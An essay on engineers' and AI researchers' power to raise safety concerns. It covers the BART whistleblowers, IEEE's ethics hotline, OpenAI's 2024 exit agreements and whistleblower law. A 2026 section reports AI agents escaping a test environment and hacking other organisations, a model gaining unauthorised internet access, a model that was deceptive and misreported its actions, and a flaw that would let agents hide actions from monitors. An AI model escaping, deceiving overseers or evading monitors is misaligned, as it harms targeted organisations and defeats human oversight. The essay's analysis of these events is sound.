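Employees can put more pressure on a company than a journal or a conference can, but they risk their jobs. In 1972 BART, the new rail system around San Francisco, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unreliable. IEEE later took their side in court, and for a year in the 1990s it ran a hotline for engineers in similar trouble. In 2024, when former OpenAI staff stood to lose their equity if they criticised the company, no professional body appears to have intervened. OpenAI backed down within a week of the story reaching the press.

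### The warnings about BART's trains

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) belonged to a public district with a board of 12 directors. Its trains were to run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. A consortium of three engineering firms directed construction, and in 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract to design and install the train control system. BART also had its own engineers, who checked the work and prepared to maintain the system.

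The most detailed account is Stephen Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University, led the campaign for IEEE to support the engineers, so he was not neutral. He worked from more than 40 documents and did not interview the participants. His *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* lists a 1980 book on the dispute, *Divided Loyalties*, which he thought gave mainly management's view.

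Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer and senior member of IEEE, had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group responsible for train control. Starting in April 1969, he sent his superiors five memos about his doubts. In one report he predicted that once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer analyst who worked with him, also wrote critical memos, and got vague replies and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, objected to the way BART and the consortium supervised installation and testing, and thought BART was giving the public unrealistic opening dates.

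Late in 1971 the three men took their concerns to Daniel Helix, one of BART's directors. Helix circulated a report to the board and top management, then told the press. Hjortsvang thought Helix going public was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals, according to Friedlander, who wrote about BART for IEEE's magazine, IEEE Spectrum. In February 1972 the board heard a consultant present the criticisms and the contractors reply. It voted ten to two to back its managers.

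Management then worked out who had gone to Helix. In early March it told the three to resign or be fired, and when they refused, it fired them without giving written reasons. Hjortsvang said the general manager accused them of disloyalty. Blankenzee later alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him.

BART carried its first passengers on 11 September 1972. Three weeks later the train control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers. A report for the California legislature, a panel of senior engineers and several other studies broadly confirmed the three men's concerns. The report for the legislature criticised the project's management but did not mention the engineers.

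### IEEE's brief and the settlement

The California Society of Professional Engineers, to which Bruder belonged, was the first society to help. He telephoned its president shortly before the board meeting. The society investigated, concluded that the three engineers had acted in the public interest, and sent the state senate a report that became the starting point for the legislature's inquiry. BART's top managers refused to meet the society. The society took some steps towards suing on the engineers' behalf but never did.

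IEEE took longer to act. Unger published his account in September 1973, in the newsletter of IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology. The following March, the committee called on IEEE to support the three engineers and set up a permanent way to help others. Its suggestions included investigations, lawsuits and "the public condemnation of unfair employer practices", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, an article by members critical of IEEE's later record. Two more groups within IEEE considered the matter before IEEE's lawyers filed a brief on 9 January 1975, almost three years after the dismissals.

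By then the engineers were suing BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. IEEE entered the case as an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", which offers arguments without being a party. Its lawyers left the facts aside and asked the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, and that an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. If the court had agreed, engineers could have relied on their professional duties in disputes with employers, a protection no professional society could create by changing its own code of ethics.

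The court never decided the point, because the engineers accepted BART's offer to settle, reportedly for $75,000, about 8 per cent of what they had claimed. They were short of money and unsure of winning, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they had prompted Helix to act. BART could easily afford the settlement on a project that had cost around $1.5 billion.

IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, by the retired engineer Walter Elden, credits IEEE's brief with bringing about the settlement. BART did make its offer shortly after IEEE filed, but the official reports had already supported the engineers' warnings, which gave BART other reasons to avoid a trial. The brief probably helped, though nobody can say how much.

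Unger regretted the lost precedent, but thought a later case had taken the principle further. In that case, Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, had objected to testing a drug she considered unsafe. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against her in 1980, but it held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and accepted that a professional code of ethics can sometimes express such a policy. California's courts have since required employees to base such claims on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation, so an engineer there could not rely on IEEE's code alone.

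### The ethics hotline and why IEEE closed it

In 1978 IEEE created a Member Conduct Committee to discipline members who broke its code and to support those who suffered for following it. IEEE's Board had wanted only the disciplinary role, but its US Activities Board insisted on both. The committee's first request for support came from Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job after warning that a new police dispatch system would impair New York City's 911 emergency service. IEEE backed her, but the committee did not publicise the case and was then almost inactive for 18 years, probably because so few members knew it could help them.

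The procedure also deterred requests. Under an older edition of IEEE's policies, a member had to submit a notarised affidavit within two years of the incident, with the names of the employer and witnesses, the relevant parts of the code and any supporting documents. The committee then had 120 days to prepare a preliminary report. It needed a waiver from the member before contacting the employer or outsiders. It also had to send the employer a letter saying it did not intend to bargain over pay or conditions. IEEE's Board made the final decision.

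In August 1996 a new Ethics Committee, which Unger belonged to and later chaired, opened an ethics hotline, a less formal service staffed by volunteers. They dealt with one or two enquiries a week, mostly by email. They gave no legal advice, did not speak for IEEE and never told callers what to do. One caller had found a misplaced valve in a respirator for infants that could expose them to dangerously high lung pressure. Another reported that his group was behind schedule and so planned to cut back on testing its software for monitoring intensive-care patients. A third said that managers had told him to falsify test results on computer chips to cheat the supplier.

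In two cases the volunteers suggested applying to the Member Conduct Committee, which recommended support, and IEEE's Executive Committee agreed. It had not supported an engineer since Edgerton's case. IEEE also voted to support Salvador Castro, whose employer had fired him after he found a defect in its breathing equipment for infants. The volunteers told some other callers that they seemed to have been treated badly but would struggle to prove it, and would probably do better to look for another job. Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, admits that nobody had carefully investigated most of the cases, and that the outcomes were mostly unknown. The hotline's record therefore shows that engineers wanted advice, but gives much less evidence of how often it helped.

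In July 1997 IEEE's Insurance Committee told Unger that it was recommending that the hotline be closed because it was too risky. The Executive Committee closed it in August without hearing from the Ethics Committee. IEEE's lawyers had warned that the hotline could lead to lawsuits. Unger replied that almost anything IEEE did could lead to a lawsuit. When he checked with other organisations, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had about as many members as IEEE, reported taking more than 7,000 calls a year on its ethics hotline without ever being sued over it. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which had advised academics about job disputes for decades, also reported no lawsuits over its advice.

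The Executive Committee then appointed a task force, which obtained insurance quotes of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover and recommended reopening the hotline. The Executive Committee rejected the recommendation in February 1998. Its treasurer said the Insurance Committee considered the policies unsatisfactory, but did not say why. IEEE's president sent Unger out of the room while the lawyer gave his advice.

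Almost all these details come from Unger, who was fighting to save the hotline, but his critics within IEEE have not published a competing account. The editors of IEEE's magazines told Elden's group in 2017 that nothing had appeared since 1998 to justify the Board's restrictions. The lawyers' concern had some basis, since the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had to pay $4.74 million in damages and costs after a dispute over one of its standards. Yet IEEE took a larger legal risk with its standards work, which it considered essential and ran without liability insurance because the premiums were so high.

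IEEE's lawyers also blocked a proposed support fund, which would have used members' voluntary donations to help engineers in trouble. They feared the fund might endanger IEEE's charitable tax status and suggested asking the tax authorities for a ruling. When Unger's committee agreed, it met a new objection, that the request might prompt the authorities to examine IEEE's other activities. The AAUP, which had the same tax status, had run a similar fund for more than 40 years.

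Some leaders objected on principle. Wally Read, a former IEEE president, told the Member Conduct Committee in 1998 that IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between employees and employers, according to *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV* on the engineering history site ETHW. In 2005 the Board wrote that restriction into the committee's manual. In *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, Elden (2015) reports that a senior staff manager told him it covered ethical disputes as well as union matters. Elden speculates that some directors wanted to protect employers. A more charitable explanation is that IEEE's members include both managers and the people they manage, and its constitution keeps it out of collective bargaining, so its leaders had reasons to avoid any dispute over somebody's job.

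In *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs* (2017), Elden, Larsen and colleagues asked IEEE to repeal the restriction and a bylaw that stopped the committee from advising individuals. They pointed out that the 1978 support procedure was still in IEEE's policies, although the committee could no longer use it. Elden says the Board voted in November 2017 to restore both services.

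It is unclear what came of that vote. The Institute (2019), IEEE's publication for members, reported that a committee would consider appointing an ombudsperson and creating a whistleblower programme. Later that year it reported that work on advice and support policies was still under way. By 2021 the main change was a central system for reporting ethics violations, described in The Institute (2021). The current reporting service accepts only complaints with a clear connection to IEEE's own policies, operations or interests, according to IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*. An engineer with evidence that an employer's product was dangerous would therefore have to report it elsewhere.

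### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's employees were better paid than BART's engineers and had much more to lose. A large part of their pay came as equity units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits. Staff who had earned, or "vested", these units expected to keep them when they left.

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Piper later reported that OpenAI gave some people only seven days to decide and warned them that they might be unable to sell their equity if they did not sign.

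Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had left the month before without signing the agreement. He told the New York Times that the equity at stake was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. Few people could afford to make the same choice, and the agreements prevented those who signed from telling colleagues what they had given up.

The day after the first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman in 2023, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to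 criticise them.

ACM, IEEE and AAAI do not appear to have taken any part in this. OpenAI changed course because a journalist published leaked documents and, presumably, because current employees were angry to learn what would happen when they left. The company was competing for researchers with Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the story gave those researchers a reason to go elsewhere. A professional body could also have publicised the agreements, but it would have needed a member willing to show it one.

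On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because the companies held important information about risks and had only weak obligations to share it. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

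The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbade criticism over risks, and to stop threatening staff's vested equity. They also asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", and not to punish people who went public with confidential information about risks after those channels had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets where employees had an adequate way to raise concerns.

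The letter did not name ACM or IEEE as the independent organisation, though either might seem an obvious choice, and neither appears to have offered. Three eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter as individuals. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, represented the group free of charge. In April 2025 he also acted for 12 former OpenAI employees who asked a federal court to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. The BART engineers had relied on IEEE for this kind of legal help in 1975.

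### Why a society can do so little

In both cases the employer assigned the work and controlled the evidence. Hjortsvang knew about the faults in the train control system because BART had sent him to work at Westinghouse. OpenAI's staff knew about its models because they worked on them, under contracts that kept the details confidential. BART could dismiss its engineers immediately, whereas OpenAI kept power over its staff even after they left. IEEE had nothing that BART needed and could at most make a lawsuit slightly riskier for BART.

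A society could offer an employee advice, money or publicity, but the help has to arrive in time. Elden notes that in all three of IEEE's main cases, BART, Edgerton and Castro, the engineers had lost their jobs before IEEE supported them. A 120-day investigation would have been useless to an OpenAI employee with a week to sign an agreement. The employee also could not safely have sent IEEE the documents its procedure required.

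Research on software engineers suggests that these constraints are common well beyond AI. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen et al., 2023) surveyed 115 people in software jobs and interviewed 21, across five continents. Participants' ethical concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and recurring subjects included military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Many had tried to act on their concerns, but their employers' incentives and their own need for a salary or a visa often stood in the way. The researchers concluded that engineers needed help building collective power more than help spotting ethical problems.

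The participants volunteered, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. It also relied on their own accounts of disputes, without the managers' side. But its findings agree with those of *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), for which Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. Even these workers found that product launches took priority and that raising concerns put them at personal risk. The computer science students whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed more recently felt similar financial pressure.

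Anonymous reporting would not remove all these risks. BART's managers identified the three engineers within days of the board meeting, and a frontier company could often do the same, since only a few people may know about a test result. Citing a code of ethics to refuse a task does not help much either, since a manager can give the task to somebody else.

### Who the law protects now

Since the 2024 letter, California has passed a law that meets some of its demands. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects reports about catastrophic risk even when the company has not broken any law. It defines such a risk, roughly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules from August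 2026. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| Law | Who may use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate |
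| EU directive, with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and the public in limited circumstances |
| Proposed US federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |

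SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few people. An employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, but an engineer who notices the same danger while working on a product may not. The law excludes contractors, although frontier companies use many of them for testing. Kokotajlo's position would be uncertain, because the law refers to employees and he spoke out after he had left. The law also does not protect anyone who goes to the press. Other staff can use California's general whistleblower law, but only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a law or regulation.

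SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. A frontier developer may not enforce a contract that prevents them from making a protected report, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a safety researcher from writing to the attorney general. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the employee wins, the court can award legal fees.

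Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Such a channel might have helped the BART engineers, who damaged their case by lying about their contact with Helix. They could have reported the faults without approaching a director in secret.

The EU protects more people, but only when they report breaches of the law. The directive gives little help to an employee who thinks that a lawful release is reckless. It does allow disclosure to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. An employee in San Francisco could report a breach of the AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, but would still depend mainly on American law if the company fired them for it.

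The federal bill would come closer to what the 2024 signatories wanted, since it covers former staff and contractors and does not require the reported conduct to break the law. It would let people who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department and, if the department is slow, sue in federal court. Companies could not use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect reports to the press or to a professional body.

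Federal securities law bans agreements that stop people from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The complaint relied on a rule written to protect investors, which shows that federal law offered little to people worried about AI safety.

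### What a society could add to the law

These laws do part of what IEEE tried to do in 1975, when its lawyers had to persuade a court that an engineer's contract contained an unwritten duty to the public. An employee covered by SB 53 can rely on a statute and does not need to prove that a code of ethics binds the employer, so a professional society's opinion on whether the employee behaved ethically matters less than it did.

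But someone has to pay for the lawsuit. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees only to an employee who wins, and winning could take years. The BART engineers settled partly because they had run out of money. IEEE's abandoned support fund would be more useful now than in 1996, because it could pay for claims with a clear legal basis. IEEE would have to resolve the tax question, but the AAUP's long experience suggests that it can.

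A society could also pay for legal advice before anyone makes a report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people in the United States who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected breach of the law. It would not protect them if they sent the same material to ACM. A society should therefore put members in touch with independent lawyers and avoid collecting evidence itself, which would also reduce the legal risk that worried IEEE. The advice would be most valuable to people who are unsure whether SB 53 covers them, since a mistake about that could end their careers.

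Courts might also need a society's expertise. SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause" to believe that a serious danger exists, and a judge may not know what a competent AI researcher would infer from a set of test results. ACM or IEEE could find experts to explain this, or file a brief as IEEE did for the BART engineers. Another edition of IEEE's policies still lists separate policies on amicus briefs and ethical support.

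Publicly criticising employers would be harder. The 1974 resolution called on IEEE to condemn unfair employers in public, as the AAUP does by publishing a list of universities it has censured for violating academic freedom. A similar list of AI companies could put off recruits, as the news about OpenAI's agreements may have done. But a society would need solid evidence to defend itself against a defamation claim, and companies could refuse to cooperate with its inquiries. Its members might also include the managers it was criticising.

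Other organisations can provide most of this without those conflicts. The Signals Network, a nonprofit, already gives whistleblowers legal and practical support, and Lessig did not charge the OpenAI group for his work. ACM and IEEE have more technical experts, and members who might donate to a fund. Unless the two bodies use those advantages, employees of frontier AI companies have little reason to turn to them first.

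Even a well-funded employee with a strong legal claim can't stop a release. A report to the attorney general may start an inquiry, but SB 53 does not require the company to delay the release during the inquiry.

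## Who decides at a frontier company: the 2026 staff letter and OpenAI's training pauses

A company can delay the release of its own model, but an employee's report can't force it to. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice and cancelled the launch of a new one. It made these decisions under its own safety rules, and its published accounts of them don't mention any professional body. That summer, more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed a letter asking the US government to help the industry slow down if it ever had to.

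### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The letter, published on 28 July 2026, concerned the use of AI to automate AI research, which the leading companies believed they might be close to achieving. The signatories saw a real risk that models would then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. These tools might include ways for companies and countries to check that their rivals had slowed down too.

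The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies developing frontier models. akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list on GitHub, counted 867 who gave their names and 267 who stayed anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. Recruiters and sales staff also signed, so the list represents the companies' workforces more than any one occupation.

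Signing the 2026 letter carried much less risk than signing the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which criticised the signatories' own employers. Even so, almost a quarter of the 2026 signatories withheld their names. Some may have worked for companies whose leaders had not signed, or disliked publicity.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reported that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. ACM's AI group had fewer members than that worldwide in 2024. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026).

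The letter was a statement by the companies' employees, so ACM and IEEE could not have signed it. The list of signatories gives their employers and job titles, but not whether they belonged to either body. SiliconANGLE mentioned the letter alongside other recent appeals from technology companies, a group of economists and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but none from a professional body. ACM or IEEE may have commented on the letter later, but a comment from either would probably have carried less weight with a government than the signatures of people who run the laboratories.

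The signatories asked a government for help with something their employers publicly supported, and they did not threaten to withhold anything. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff can make a frontier company do something it does not want to do. It is better evidence that employees of rival companies can organise quickly without a professional body.

### Why a chief executive needed a letter

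Amodei could have slowed Anthropic down without asking anyone outside the company. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors that carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

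Anthropic had already used a similar argument to loosen its own rules. In February 2026, it withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. The argument has some force, but careless companies can use it too.

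The events of that summer do not fit the prisoner's dilemma exactly, because both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training without any binding agreement. A company can probably lose a few weeks without serious harm. One company would find it much harder to begin a year-long slowdown alone, and an agreement among the companies to slow down together might violate the Sherman Act.

A professional body could in theory help with this, because its members work for competing companies. If every researcher in the industry had a duty to stop work on a model that failed an agreed test, no company would gain an advantage by ignoring the result. But the computing bodies would need nearly all researchers as members, a test those researchers accepted, and some defence against an antitrust lawsuit. The rule would also have to cover researchers in China. The signatories had good reason to turn to a government,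 which can bind companies whether or not their staff belong to a professional body and can negotiate with other governments.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the cancelled launch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

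A separate concern was Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Because OpenAI could not rule this out, the framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

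| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident and the need for stronger safeguards |
| 7 August | Pause in Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Possible Critical cyber capabilities |
| 28 August | Restart of a large training run | New safety and security requirements in place |
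| 3 September | Start of Astra's release | Safeguards that it judged sufficient |
| 20 September | Second pause, covering its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
| 28 September | Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's October launch | Poor results in safety tests |
| 1 October | Restart of training | Repairs to its research systems |

The first pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the company's largest planned run stayed on hold. It also estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing for investigating the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A large company can absorb that, although the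 delay to its research may have cost more.

OpenAI based the release of Astra largely on its own tests. One test, modelled on the July incident, gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of a set of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the company's most aligned model to date, meaning the one that most reliably does what its developers intend.

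The British government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In simulations, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the tests were different, these results do not show that OpenAI's figures were wrong, but they do show how much a conclusion about safety can depend on who designs the test. The institute reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

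Pachocki had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on 9 September. Eleven days later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its research systems. It fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training restarted 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

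During that pause OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but it was more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next one.

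### Who took the decisions

OpenAI has not named the people who decided, and its August and September posts use "we" throughout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the first pause in a post on X, saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Pachocki briefed reporters, and Jain explained the cancelled launch. All three may have taken part in the decisions, but their public explanations don't establish who made them.

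Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that this committee would have the power to halt a release. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions the committee, so it is unclear whether the committee used that power or needed to.

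A few directors can therefore keep a frontier model off the market, as a licensed engineer could under the kind of law that Texas and California never passed. Their power comes from their board seats and a state official's conditions, not from membership of a profession.

Less senior employees also have some power to stop work. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This resembles the authority that the Challenger engineers lacked. But OpenAI granted it and can withdraw it, and it applies to training runs and evaluations already under way, not to the company's plans.

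OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers flagged the model's behaviour in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The researchers seem to have had far more influence than BART's engineers did in 1972, even though the researchers had no licence and no professional body behind them. The important difference was that management accepted their findings. If it had rejected them, the researchers would have had little recourse beyond the whistleblower laws.

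### Which outsiders had a say

In August a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay Astra. The administration was then working on a process for evaluating models before release, but Axios reported that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. Fortune (2026) reported that the government later received early access to Astra, as did companies that OpenAI declined to name in its programme for trusted cybersecurity users.

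Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had a closer view of OpenAI's systems. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted its large training run. Earlier in 2026, the two organisations had run a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors.

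METR and Redwood reported those findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI described the restart in a statement the next day. Outsiders could therefore examine the company's security and embarrass it if they found problems, but OpenAI did not need their approval to resume training.

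ACM would have had even less to withhold from OpenAI than METR and Redwood did. Both had access, and OpenAI might want to keep offering it, since a favourable report from an independent reviewer could reassure customers and officials. A professional society that wanted similar influence would need staff who could examine these systems, and the company would still have to let them in.

### One person's duty and a company's decision

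A researcher who refuses to work on a frontier model is one of hundreds of contributors, and may also know too little to judge the whole project. The people who test for deception and the people who repair the security systems may never see each other's findings.

Anthropic's response to its own problems shows how much more a manager can do than an individual engineer. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 1 September it had paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave safeguard work to researchers who normally trained new models. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria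 before returning to their old jobs. An engineer who felt a professional duty to work on security could only have asked for a transfer.

The spending is also beyond the reach of professional discipline. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' combined capital spending plans for the year. The total covers much more than frontier models, but it shows the scale on which executives and boards commit money, often before anyone knows what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. By the time a researcher sees a worrying test result, investors and customers may already be counting on the model.

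A professional duty could still matter if it bound a company's leaders. A law could make the chief executive personally responsible for approving each release, whatever their training. But that duty would come with the office, like a director's duties under company law, and a court or regulator would enforce it. A computing society would have no obvious role unless the law also required the executive to get a member's approval.

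### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". He later named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

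Nvidia does not compete with OpenAI in quite the same way as the other companies in the accord, but it sells the chips that much of the industry depends on. Unsurprisingly, none of the signatories represented a profession or the companies' employees. The government wanted commitments about how companies would behave, and only their leaders could make them. ACM could not have promised anything comparable on behalf of its members. A professional body might have a role in the accord's audits if companies or the government wanted a recognised standard for the auditors.

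The accord gave the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" only a little of what they had asked for. Internal controls and audits could become part of a system for slowing development, but Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A dialogue on advanced AI, which the United States and China had agreed to a few days earlier, came closest to the international effort the staff wanted. There is no clear evidence that the letter led to either agreement.

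### Whether scarce talent gives researchers power

The signatories' employers did need their labour. Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because companies could not find enough of them. He defined bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. A company that loses researchers has to delay projects or pay heavily for replacements, while the researchers can usually find another well-paid job.

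Belfield's main evidence that AI specialists were scarce was their pay. Those with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, and the best-known researchers earned millions. Estimates of the number of qualified people varied widely, from about 22,000 to 300,000. He also cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

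His strongest case was Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract that Google was working on. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it in April 2018. In June the company announced it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. The same year, 50 researchers pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre that was working with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons.

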